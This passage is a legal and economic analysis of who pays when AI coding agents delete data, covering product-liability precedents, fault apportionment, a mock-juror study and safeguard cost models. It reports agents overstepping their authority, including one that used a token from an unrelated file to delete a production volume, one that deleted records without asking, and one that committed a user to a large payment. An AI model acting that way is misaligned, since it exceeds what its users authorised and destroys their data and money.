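One of the vendor's strongest answers comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a reversing school bus hit a driver who worked for the bus company. The manufacturer had offered an optional alarm that sounds when a bus backs up. The company declined it because it expected the neighbours to complain about the noise, and told its drivers to use the horn. New York's highest court held that the bus was not defective for lacking the alarm. As DiFiore restates the rule, a product without an optional safety feature is not defective if three conditions hold:

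- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the feature is available.
- In some normal uses, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
- The buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of doing without it in the way the buyer intends to use the product.

The rule gives an expert buyer's choice much more weight in a design case than the sophisticated-user defence does. It can also defeat a claim by someone who had no say in the purchase, like the injured driver. If a clinic knowingly declined an approval step for its records agent, the vendor could try to use that decision against a patient's claim.

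*Fasolas* extended the rule to rental companies. A man rented a small loader and died when a tree came through the open front of the cab. An optional door, at $800 to $1,000, might have saved him, but the rental company had bought the loader without one. The lower courts thought the rule could not protect the manufacturer when the buyer was a rental company, because a rental company does not control how customers use the machine. DiFiore disagreed and ordered a new trial, reasoning that a rental company may know its customers and can choose whom to rent to. By the same logic, an IT consultancy that sets up agents for small firms might count as the informed buyer.

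If a software company switches off approvals for an agent that works in a sandbox with no live credentials, all three conditions plausibly hold. The company knows about the approval step because it had to turn it off, the agent is reasonably safe in a sandbox, and only the company knows what data is at stake. If the company later moves the agent to a machine that holds production keys, the third condition becomes harder for the vendor to meet. Weighing the risk then requires some idea of how often the agent looks for keys, and the vendor may be the only one who knows that. By contrast, someone buying a bus without an alarm can understand that drivers cannot see behind them without any secret data from the manufacturer.

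Actual awareness is a demanding standard. The New York Appellate Digest (2021) reports a case in which a reversing truck ran over a worker. His employer, who had bought the truck, testified that he had not known a back-up alarm was available, and the design claim survived. What a user *should* have known does not meet this standard, although under *Johnson* it can be enough to excuse a missing warning.

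Defaults matter because the rule rests on the buyer having made "a well-considered decision" to do without the feature. A customer who installs an agent that runs commands without asking, and never opens the settings page, has made no decision. In a similar case, a dealer ordered a farm tractor without the rollover protection that normally came as standard, and it reached its eventual owner that way. The New York Appellate Division revived the design claim against the manufacturer. A vendor that wants the benefit of *Scarangella* should therefore ship the agent with approvals on and record who turned them off, when, and what the screen displayed at the time.

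### Removed guards and off switches

When a user disables a safety feature that comes as standard, vendors will cite another New York decision, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to speed up production, and a worker's hand was caught in the machine. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even though it had known what the factory was doing, because it had sold a safe machine and had no duty to make one that nobody could abuse.

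A developer who rewrites the harness's code to remove the approval step resembles that factory. Most users instead click a setting that the vendor provided, and the closer precedent for them is *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. The New York Court of Appeals refused to dismiss the claim because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely made the forklift usable without the guard. Under the New York Appellate Division's decision in *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc.*, the exception covers products made "to permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. An option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` permits such use, and advertising that praises uninterrupted work might encourage it.

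Even if the vendor loses the protection of *Robinson*, the claimant must still prove that an agent with an off switch is not reasonably safe. The vendor can still argue, under *Scarangella*, that an informed buyer chose to use the switch. This is therefore the better defence for most vendors, and its strength depends on how well the vendor explained the choice.

Users can also reply that the guard was defective from the start. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc.*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) considered a post-hole digger whose plastic shield covered a rotating shaft. The shield kept breaking when it hit the ground, and after about four years the farmer who owned the digger took the shield off. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when the shaft caught her jacket. The distributor and the dealer cited *Robinson*, but the court upheld the verdict against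 both because the jury could find that the shield itself was defectively designed. Engineers had known that the shield might touch the ground and had never tested whether it would survive.

A user who switched off approvals after hundreds of pointless requests can make the same argument, that the guard had stopped working before anyone removed it. They would need the harness's log to show how many requests there were and how few concerned anything dangerous. The dissenting judge in *Hoover* objected that the farmer had ignored plain warnings and declined to buy a $40 replacement shield that took half an hour to fit. A similar objection would apply to a user who turned off all approvals when they could have spent two minutes limiting them to deletions.

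A warning claim can also survive when the removal of a guard defeats the design claim. In the Second Circuit's *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), a 17-year-old in his first week at a grocery store caught his hand in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but it was removed while the store owned the machine. New York's highest court had advised in 1998 that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of using a machine without its guard, even if the removal defeats a design claim.

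Hobart argued that everybody knows meat grinders are dangerous. The Second Circuit answered that a warning can alert people to a danger and also inform them of a way to avoid it. Drivers can already see the hill that a "steep grade" sign warns about, but they may not know they can avoid it unless the sign also shows a detour. Liriano may have known that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that it came with a guard and that he could ask for it.

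New employees often inherit an agent that a colleague configured months ago. They may know that agents make mistakes but not that this one used to ask before deleting things. A line on the screen saying that approvals are off, with a button to restore them, would warn them and take very little effort to add. A failure-to-warn claim still needs proof of causation. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later claim that failed partly because nothing suggested that a missing warning had caused the injury. A vendor that loses on this point may also pay only a small share of the damages. The jury in *Liriano* divided responsibility between Hobart and the store and assigned Hobart only 5 percent.

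### Component makers

The model developer has a separate defence as a component supplier. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a company that sells a component is liable only if the component is defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. For example, a supplier of ordinary steel need not inspect the design of every machine that contains it.

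Anthropic could argue that the model inside Cursor is such a component, because Cursor's maker decides which tools the model can use, which calls need approval and which files it can see. The same model would be harmless in a program that could only summarise documents. This argument works well if the claimant proposes an approval step or a sandbox as the alternative design.

The steel comparison works badly if the proposed alternative is a better-trained model. The tendency to look for other credentials after an authentication error comes from the model, and a developer that advertises a model for use in coding agents can hardly call that use unforeseeable. The comparison is also weaker if the developer helped tune the vendor's harness, because that may count as substantially participating in the integration. Contracts, emails and shared test results between the two companies would show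 how much the developer helped.

The agent vendor cannot use the rule to shift responsibility for a defective model to the model's supplier, because a company that sells a finished product is responsible to the injured person for the parts it chose. The vendor may instead argue that the agent is only a component of the user's system, which also contains the user's database, tokens and host. That description fits a programming kit that a bank's engineers build into their own software, but it hardly fits a coding agent that comes with its own tools, prompts and default permissions and can run commands as soon as the customer installs it.

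A vendor that blames another company's part also needs evidence about the alternative design. The manufacturer in *Uniroyal* argued that the rim was defective because its maker could have shaped it to reject the wrong tyre. The jury disagreed, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld that finding, noting that nobody had shown how the change would affect the rim's cost, its behaviour on the road or the ease of fitting the correct tyre. Cursor's maker would need similar evidence against Railway. Besides showing that the API could have delayed the deletion, it would have to show what burden the delay would have placed on Railway and the customers whose scripts relied on immediate deletion, and why leaving it out was unreasonable.

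## Dividing the fault and the money

A jury that finds several parties at fault has to assign each a percentage of the fault, and the percentages must add up to 100. In a case like PocketOS's, the jury might blame the agent vendor for a missing approval step, the host for deleting data without a delay, and the user for leaving a powerful token in a file the agent could read.

No formula determines each party's share of fault. Under the Restatement (Third)'s volume on apportionment, jurors should consider how each party created the risk, including what it knew about the danger, and how strongly its conduct was causally linked to the harm. Evidence from the earlier questions is therefore relevant here too. A user's expertise may be too general to excuse the vendor's failure to warn but still increase the user's share, and a vendor's incident reports can increase the vendor's share.

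Courts divide fault by percentage in tort claims, but usually not in claims for breach of contract. A liability cap can still reduce what a business user collects on a contract claim.

### How the user's carelessness counts

Vendors most often complain of broad credentials, a lack of review and missing backups.

A broad credential can help cause the deletion itself. The user's share of the fault for issuing one should depend on the choice they had. A developer who knew a narrower token was available, but issued an account-wide one to save time, deserves a larger share than one who accepted the host's easiest option. If every available token could have deleted the volume, as may have been true at Railway, choosing the broad one should add nothing to the user's share. Leaving the token where the agent could read it would still count against the user.

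A user's failure to review the agent's work matters only if a review would have stopped the action. At PocketOS, the action took nine seconds, which was too fast for a review to stop it. A vendor would have a stronger argument if someone at PocketOS had turned approvals off.

A missing backup increases the loss from a deletion without causing the deletion, much as an unfastened seat belt makes crash injuries worse. Texas has let juries consider unused seat belts since *Nabors Well Services v. Romero* (2015), while many other states exclude that evidence. A careful court would count the missing backup only against the part of the loss that a backup would have prevented. Suppose a backup would have cut a $100,000 loss to $40,000, and the user is 20 percent responsible for the deletion but 60 percent responsible for the avoidable $60,000. The user would recover 80 percent of $40,000 and 40 percent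 of $60,000, or $56,000. If a jury instead applied the 60 percent to the whole loss, the user would recover at most $40,000.

Texas also limits what counts as carelessness in a product liability case. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), a man got out of his pickup with the engine running and the gear lever between Park and Reverse, and the truck rolled back and killed him. The Texas Supreme Court held that a user has no duty to discover a product's defect or guard against it. But the man had skipped ordinary precautions, such as setting the parking brake, so the court cut the recovery by half. By that reasoning, a developer is not at fault for failing to suspect that an agent might ignore its rules, but leaving a live key in a project file is careless whether or not the agent is defective.

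Users must also take reasonable steps to limit the damage afterwards. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A founder who waited a week and let a recovery period expire could not expect the vendor to pay for the resulting loss.

### A $100,000 loss with the user half at fault

Suppose an agent deletes a business user's data, causing a $100,000 loss. The court treats the data as property, no contract limits the claim, and the jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the user, 30 percent on the agent vendor and 20 percent on the host. The amount the user can recover depends on state law.

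| Rule | When the user recovers nothing | This user recovers | States with the rule include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | Only at 100% fault | $50,000 | California, New York |
| Bar at 51% | Fault above 50% | $50,000 | Texas, Illinois |
| Bar at 50% | Fault of 50% or more | $0 | Georgia, Tennessee |
| Contributory negligence | Any fault at all | $0 | Maryland, Virginia |

One percentage point of fault can decide whether the user recovers almost half the loss. If the jury moved one point of fault from the host to the user, the user would still recover $49,000 in California but nothing in Texas. The type of claim also matters, because Maryland does not apply contributory negligence to strict liability claims.

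Most states with a bar compare the user's fault with the combined fault of all the defendants, but Minnesota compares it with each defendant's fault separately. There, this user's 50 percent would exceed both the vendor's 30 and the host's 20, so the user would recover nothing from either.

Suppose the host is insolvent, in a state where the user could otherwise recover $50,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the vendor pays $30,000 and the user doesn't recover the host's $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the vendor pays the full $50,000. It can then claim $20,000 from the host, but that claim is worth little because the host is insolvent.

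Some states divide the unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the injured party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how jurors assign blame for AI accidents, cite the California case *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983). The court split an insolvent defendant's shortfall two to one between a plaintiff who was 20 percent at fault and another defendant who was 10 percent at fault. By the same method, our user would absorb $12,500 of the host's share and the vendor $7,500, so the vendor would pay $37,500 in all.

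Other states impose joint and several liability only on defendants whose share of responsibility exceeds a threshold. In Texas that threshold is generally 50 percent, so this vendor would owe only $30,000.

### The same loss suffered by a blameless patient

Suppose the percentages stay the same, but the $100,000 loss falls on the clinic patient whose allergy record the agent deleted. The clinic is the user. The bars in the first table no longer matter, because the patient has no share of the fault. If all three can pay, she collects $50,000 from the clinic, $30,000 from the vendor and $20,000 from the host.

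If the host is insolvent, the results differ from those for the careless business user:

| Injured party | Rule for the missing share | Most the vendor must pay | Injured party's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, 50% at fault | Several liability | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| User, 50% at fault | Proportional reallocation | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| User, 50% at fault | Joint and several liability | $50,000 | $50,000 |
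| Patient, no fault | Several liability | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Patient, no fault | Proportional reallocation | $37,500 | $100,000 |
| Patient, no fault | Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A vendor that pays the patient the full $100,000 can seek contribution (repayment of the others' shares) from the clinic. If the two divide the host's missing share in proportion to their fault, the clinic ends up paying $62,500 and the vendor $37,500.

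If the clinic is insolvent as well, the patient collects only $30,000 under several liability, while joint and several liability makes the vendor pay $100,000 for an accident that was 30 percent its fault. Vendors reasonably object that this invites people to sue whichever company has money. But somebody has to bear the loss when a clinic cannot pay, and the patient is the only party who did nothing wrong. She could not choose the clinic's software or check its finances. A business that picked its own host has a weaker claim to the protection of joint and several liability.

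California compromises by making defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for harm such as pain. If $40,000 of the patient's $100,000 loss were pain and suffering, a vendor 30 percent at fault could owe all $60,000 of the economic loss plus 30 percent of the $40,000, or $72,000 in total.

### When misuse or a later act frees the vendor

A vendor can sometimes avoid any share of the responsibility by proving that the user misused the agent in a way no reasonable vendor would have foreseen. Misuse that the vendor should have foreseen usually changes only each side's percentage. Connecting a coding agent to a live database is foreseeable because vendors sell agents for that kind of work, and a stray key in a configuration file is hard to call unforeseeable given Anthropic's own incident log. Letting a coding agent control a hospital's infusion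 pumps would be much closer to unforeseeable misuse. A user who removes a standard guard may also lose the design claim, under the rules on altered products.

The vendor may also argue that there was a superseding cause, a later event so extraordinary that the law treats it as replacing the vendor's fault. Someone else's ordinary carelessness seldom qualifies. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and drove into a street excavation, badly injuring a worker. New York's highest court refused to excuse the contractor, because a car entering the site was exactly what a proper barrier should have prevented. A user's overly powerful token is similar if the vendor left out an approval step, since one purpose of that step is to protect users who hold powerful credentials.

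Vendors have a better argument when the user makes the loss worse after the agent's mistake. In *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), an oil tanker broke away from its mooring off Hawaii. Its captain got it out of immediate danger, then failed to keep track of its position and ran it aground. The US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the captain's extraordinary negligence was the superseding cause of the grounding, so Exxon could not recover the value of the ship from the companies it blamed for the mooring failure. Suppose an agent deletes a volume and the host gives the user 48 hours to restore it, but the user reads the notice and deletes the remaining snapshots to save money. The vendor might still owe something for the initial disruption, but probably not for the permanent loss.

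Agents make foreseeability harder to judge because neither the vendor nor the user can predict the exact steps an agent will take. One proposed test is whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that this test helps to establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide the fault. An expert user, after all, can also foresee the general risk of an unwanted deletion.

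### Why "the AI did it" frees nobody

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, applies to the model developer, the agent vendor and a business user whose customers sue. Yao describes it as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. A vendor can still argue that the user's token caused the loss, that the harm was unforeseeable or that the host deserves most of the blame, because the statute still allows evidence on all three points. The statute therefore prevents defendants from shifting fault to the agent, but it doesn't determine how to divide that fault among the remaining parties.

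Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concludes that businesses will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) likewise presents the remarks as a message to businesses that use agents.

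These remarks would not help a court choose between a vendor and a user. They are one official's view, and Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports them. Private companies also cannot sue under the FTC Act. Ferguson was talking about tools that follow instructions, and nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete anything. Brinsa adds that the agent still stayed within the access it had, but both the customer and the host helped create that access.

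An agent's autonomy can still protect people from liability under laws that require intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave no one liable. A negligence claim is easier in this respect because the claimant has to prove carelessness rather than intent.

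Colorado has passed a law, SB 26-189, that requires courts to allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and this rule applies only to claims under state antidiscrimination law over consequential decisions that covered automated technology materially influenced. If a bank's software unlawfully rejected a loan applicant because of her race, a court would divide the fault between the bank and the software's developer. The rule would not apply if an agent deleted the bank's loan records.

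### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Jurors may want to blame the agent even though the law does not let them. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 US adults online, trained them in a simplified version of negligence law and gave each of them two of four accidents to judge. This produced 398 records, one for each participant and accident. The experiment had three phases:

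1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
3. The researchers explained how the law turns percentages into money, gave them a live calculator and asked them to divide the fault once more.

One of the accidents closely resembles the cases in this field. Mr V, who owned an electronics store, shared a web server with his neighbour Mr U, who ran a restaurant. Mr V managed the server but did not label the files or turn on free backups, despite two emails recommending both. Mr U gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also held Mr V's data. The AI found the disk full, assumed that order records older than a week were irrelevant and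 deleted them without asking. Mr V lost $100,000. The researchers told participants that the AI company could easily have built a feature to ask for consent first.

About 36 percent of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one of the two accidents they judged. In the data-loss case, the AI received some fault in 37 percent of the records. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone, and placed no separate blame on the company that made it.

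Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI to the victim or user instead of to the company. Three participants judging an accident involving a leaked manuscript each began by assigning 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. If the company inherits all the blame the AI loses, the company's share rises to 55 percent and the victim's and user's shares stay the same. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. It went to the user alone in 31 records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

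The other measure counts only shifts beyond what would result from removing the AI and keeping everyone else's shares in proportion. In this example, that proportional split is roughly 12, 47 and 41. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27 percent. One of the three participants ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell once the AI was removed.

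The 73 percent figure depends on the view that a company should answer for all of its AI's conduct, much as an employer answers for an employee. The paper uses that view as a reference point without fully endorsing it. The 27 percent figure is therefore better evidence that jurors actively shift blame to people near the accident. But a proportional adjustment can also decide a case. Suppose a juror starts with 40 percent for the user, 20 for the vendor, 15 for the host and 25 for the agent. If the juror assigns the agent's 25 to the vendor, the user stays at 40 and recovers $60,000 of a $100,000 loss. If the juror instead divides the agent's 25 among the other three in proportion to their shares, the user's share rises to about 53 percent and a Texas court awards nothing.

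Learning about the money changed few answers. Where participants had learned of a rule with a cut-off, their answers crossed it in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. After learning that a victim 50 percent at fault would get nothing, one participant in the data-loss case lowered Mr V's share of the fault from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care together cause an indivisible harm. If the clinic in the earlier example could not pay its $50,000, the patient could collect it from the vendor. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to reach a rich company, because the money had only a small effect in their third phase. They concede that the proposal may burden smaller developers and would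 not help when blame shifts only to the victim. The proposal would also do little for an injured business like PocketOS, because the business is itself the user and the host neither sold nor used the agent.

The study did not test expert users. Mr U had no technical skills, and Mr V, who managed the server, was the victim. But in 84 percent of the comparisons, participants gave a party with more duty or ability to prevent the harm at least as much fault as a party with less. An engineer who hands an agent a production key has a lot of both duty and ability, so jurors might shift more of the agent's blame to the engineer than the participants shifted to the restaurant owner. Unlike the participants, a real jury would also hear lawyers and deliberate.

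### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related pattern, using the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, while the system's reputation survives. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a situation they had little practice flying in because of automation.

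A developer who approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones is an obvious candidate for this role. So is the Amazon engineer whose access settings the company blamed after Kiro deleted an environment. But experiments are mixed on whether people blame the human more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both made mistakes, and a 2021 study that found more blame for automated drivers.

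The human nearest to the failure can still be at fault. A decision-maker should ask what the person knew, and whether they had the time and the means to intervene. A developer who had nine seconds and no approval prompt could not have stopped the deletion, but may have had weeks beforehand to move the token somewhere safer.

### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

A federal jury in Miami faced a similar choice between a careless user and an automated product in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured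 him.

McGee testified that he had believed the system would brake for an obstacle, according to Fintool. Tesla blamed him alone, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted by Carscoops. In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and 67 percent on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owes compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, but Tesla owes only about a third of that because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are not reduced in this way because they punish the defendant's conduct.

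In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt non-standard car features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to reverse the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

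The case is a warning to agent vendors that a jury may find the user mostly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay heavily. It offers users limited comfort, because the plaintiffs were bystanders and McGee's 67 percent share of the fault did not count against them. Florida has since barred claimants who are more than half at fault from recovering in most such cases, so a driver in McGee's position who sued over his own injuries today would probably recover nothing. An expert who loses a company database is in the same position as that driver, and the jury may also expect more of an expert than of an ordinary motorist.

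### Two tests for tracing responsibility

Legal scholars have proposed more structured ways to connect an agent's action to the people behind it. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find the step at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The framework distinguishes three kinds of interaction, and a single task can move from one to another:

- **Pure tool use:** the user controls every step, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.
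- **Collaborative planning:** the user sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, or the agent recommends something and the user does it. Yao borrows from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
- **Autonomous drift:** the agent changes its own intermediate goals or starts unvetted actions without checking with the user. Yao turns to strict product liability and to the rule on "frolic and detour", under which an employer is generally not liable for what an employee does on a private errand.

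In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to seek access to the event, but not to commit him to a payment of that size. Yao would also hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which includes checking the user's constraints during a task and keeping logs good enough to reconstruct the task afterwards.

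For PocketOS, the agent's departure from the job is fairly easy to identify. The job included fixing a problem in staging, but not using a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume. This supports the user's case, but it does not settle how much the user is at fault for leaving the token there. The test is less useful for the developer who lost 48,000 files, because deleting the old mirror was part of the assigned work and a bug in the script caused the damage.

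*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the humans who shaped it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. Courts would then apportion culpability using a causal graph that connects the system to its developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction, comparable to treating a corporation as a person, and stress that it gives the AI no legal status.

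Safety architecture is the most useful of these features in an ordinary deletion case, because a court can check whether the harness had an approval step or the host had a delay. The substitute for intent adds little, since negligence does not require intent. The substitute for foresight is risky if it rests on the model's own written account of its reasons, which can be wrong. Ferguson might also object that talk of an AI's intent and foresight encourages the habit he criticised, although Mukherjee and Chang deny that their framework treats AI as human.

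Neither test produces percentages, and courts do not have to use either. A lawyer can still combine them by marking the step in the transcript where the agent left its task, then listing everyone who could have blocked that step and what blocking it would have cost each of them. In PocketOS's case, the step is the agent's use of the token, and the list would include PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Railway.

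## How each way of assigning blame changes vendors' spending on safety

Vendors and users decide how much to spend on preventing a loss before it happens, partly based on the share they expect a court to make them pay. A rule that gives a fair result for PocketOS could still lead to more deleted databases if it leaves the party who could prevent them most cheaply with no reason to do so.

### The cost of care and the cost of accidents

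In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, some accidents are worth tolerating because preventing them would cost more than the accidents themselves. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, uses a mathematical version of this idea to compare legal rules.

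For an agent, let x be what the vendor spends each year on care for one user, and y what that user spends. The yearly probability of an accident, p(x, y), depends on both. If an accident causes a loss of L, society should minimise

x + y + p(x, y)L

The last term is the expected loss, so a 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 counts as $2,000.

Suppose the vendor could add a safeguard, such as an automatic snapshot before deletions, for $20 per user a year. The user could narrow the agent's access tokens and test backups, which would take five hours of an engineer's time a year and cost $300 at $60 an hour. The loss is $100,000, and these figures are all illustrative.

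| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| User only | $300 | 0.8% | $800 | $1,100 |
| Vendor only | $20 | 0.5% | $500 | $520 |
| Both | $320 | 0.1% | $100 | $420 |

The best outcome is for both the vendor and the expert user to take care. If only one of them will, it should be the vendor, whom Calabresi would call the cheapest cost avoider.

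### What each rule leads the parties to do

If users bear every loss and cannot see whether an agent has the safeguard, they won't pay extra for it. Adding it would cost the vendor $20 and earn nothing back, so the vendor leaves it out. The user still has a good reason to be careful, because spending $300 on care cuts the expected loss from $2,000 to $800, which brings the total cost of care and expected loss to $1,100.

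If vendors bear every loss, the vendor adds the safeguard, because it costs $20 and saves the vendor $1,500. Users who expect full compensation have no financial reason to spend $300 on care, and the total cost is $520. In practice, compensation is never quite full, because it can't restore lost time, such as a founder's weekend. But once the safeguard is in place, user care reduces the expected loss by only $400, so spending $300 on care would make sense only if users expected to bear more than three quarters of any loss.

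The best result comes from making vendors liable but refusing compensation to careless users. Under this rule, a careless user faces an expected loss of at least $500 and can avoid it by spending $300. The vendor must compensate careful users, so it adds the safeguard too, and the total cost is $420.

A well-applied design-defect or negligence test leads to the same total in a different way. The vendor adds the safeguard because it is liable only if it leaves out a reasonable one, and the user takes care because they bear the remaining loss. These rules differ in who bears the last $100 of expected loss and in how much work they create for courts, which have to decide what a reasonable safeguard was.

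Most US states divide fault by percentage instead of denying careless users any recovery, and this weakens users' incentive to take care. Suppose a jury would put 55 percent of the fault on a careless user whose agent had the safeguard. In California that user expects to bear 55 percent of $500, or $275, which is less than the $300 cost of taking care. In Texas a user more than half at fault recovers nothing, so the same user expects to bear the full $500 and takes care. The Texas rule gives users the better incentive in this example, though it seems harsh when applied to one accident.

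Contractual caps matter more than any of this for business users. The company that pays $2,400 a year for its agent has a cap of twelve months' fees. Even if the vendor always pays up to the cap, the user bears nearly all of the loss and so takes care. When the user takes care, the safeguard cuts the chance of an accident by 0.7 percentage points, which saves the vendor 0.7 percent of $2,400, or $16.80. The safeguard costs $20, so the vendor leaves it out and the total returns to $1,100. The cap would have to exceed about $2,860 to change the vendor's decision. On these figures, the standard terms that Anthropic, OpenAI, Replit and Anysphere use produce the same result as blaming the user outright.

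The ranking would reverse if the vendor's safeguard cost $750 instead of $20. The total would then be $1,250 if vendors bore every loss, but would stay at $1,100 if users did. Anyone who argues for either position in general is therefore assuming something about what safeguards cost. The vendor's cost looks low for delayed deletion and snapshots, but nobody knows what it would be for a model that never misreads an instruction.

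### When buyers can check the safeguard

The first result, in which the vendor omits a $20 safeguard that would save $700, depends on users being unable to see whether an agent has the safeguard. If users can see this, a careful user will compare an agent that costs $1,100 a year in care and expected losses, on top of its price, with a safer one that costs $400. The user would pay up to $700 more for the safer agent, and any vendor that offered it for an extra $20 would win the customer. Both sides then take care without a court order, and the total cost falls to $420.

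The best economic argument for leaving losses with expert users is that they can read the documentation, try a deletion on a dummy database to see whether the agent asks first, and negotiate with the vendor.

If only users bear the losses when an agent acts against instructions, vendors have good reason to invest in safeguards that expert users can test. A competent engineer can test an approval step, a sandbox or a snapshot in an afternoon. Vendors have less reason to invest in the model's own reliability, which is harder to test because serious failures are rare. Published test results strengthen the incentive to improve reliability, provided that buyers trust them and the test conditions resemble the buyers' own.

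Shavell noted that strict liability has the advantage of giving vendors a reason to take precautions that neither buyers nor judges would think of, because the vendor pays for every accident. Under a negligence or design-defect test, the vendor pays only when the claimant can identify the missing precaution, so the test favours visible safeguards.

Vendors could also promise to pay for users' losses as a way to show quality that customers cannot see for themselves. In the example, promising to compensate careful users in full costs a vendor with the safeguard $100 per user a year and a vendor without it $800, so the vendor without it would find the promise expensive to copy. Agent vendors' standard contracts do the opposite. This may be because a vendor cannot easily tell which customers are careful, and because a customer with a $10 million database would be the first to accept the offer.

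Blaming the user also works only if users have a realistic idea of the risk. Someone who thinks accidents are less than a quarter as likely as they are would expect to save less than $300 by taking care, and so wouldn't bother. If that user also can't see the safeguard, nobody takes care and the total is $2,000, the worst in the table. Crane's remark that he thought PocketOS was protected suggests that even a software founder can be in this position. Publicity about deleted databases has probably increased the number of users who know the danger.

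### What each position encourages

Blaming the user makes disclaimers an inexpensive way for vendors to avoid losses. A clause that shifts the loss to the customer costs the vendor the same whether the agent deletes one database or fifty. Blaming the user also encourages vendors to choose permissive defaults, because customers notice every interruption but rarely experience a disaster, and they bear the loss when one happens.

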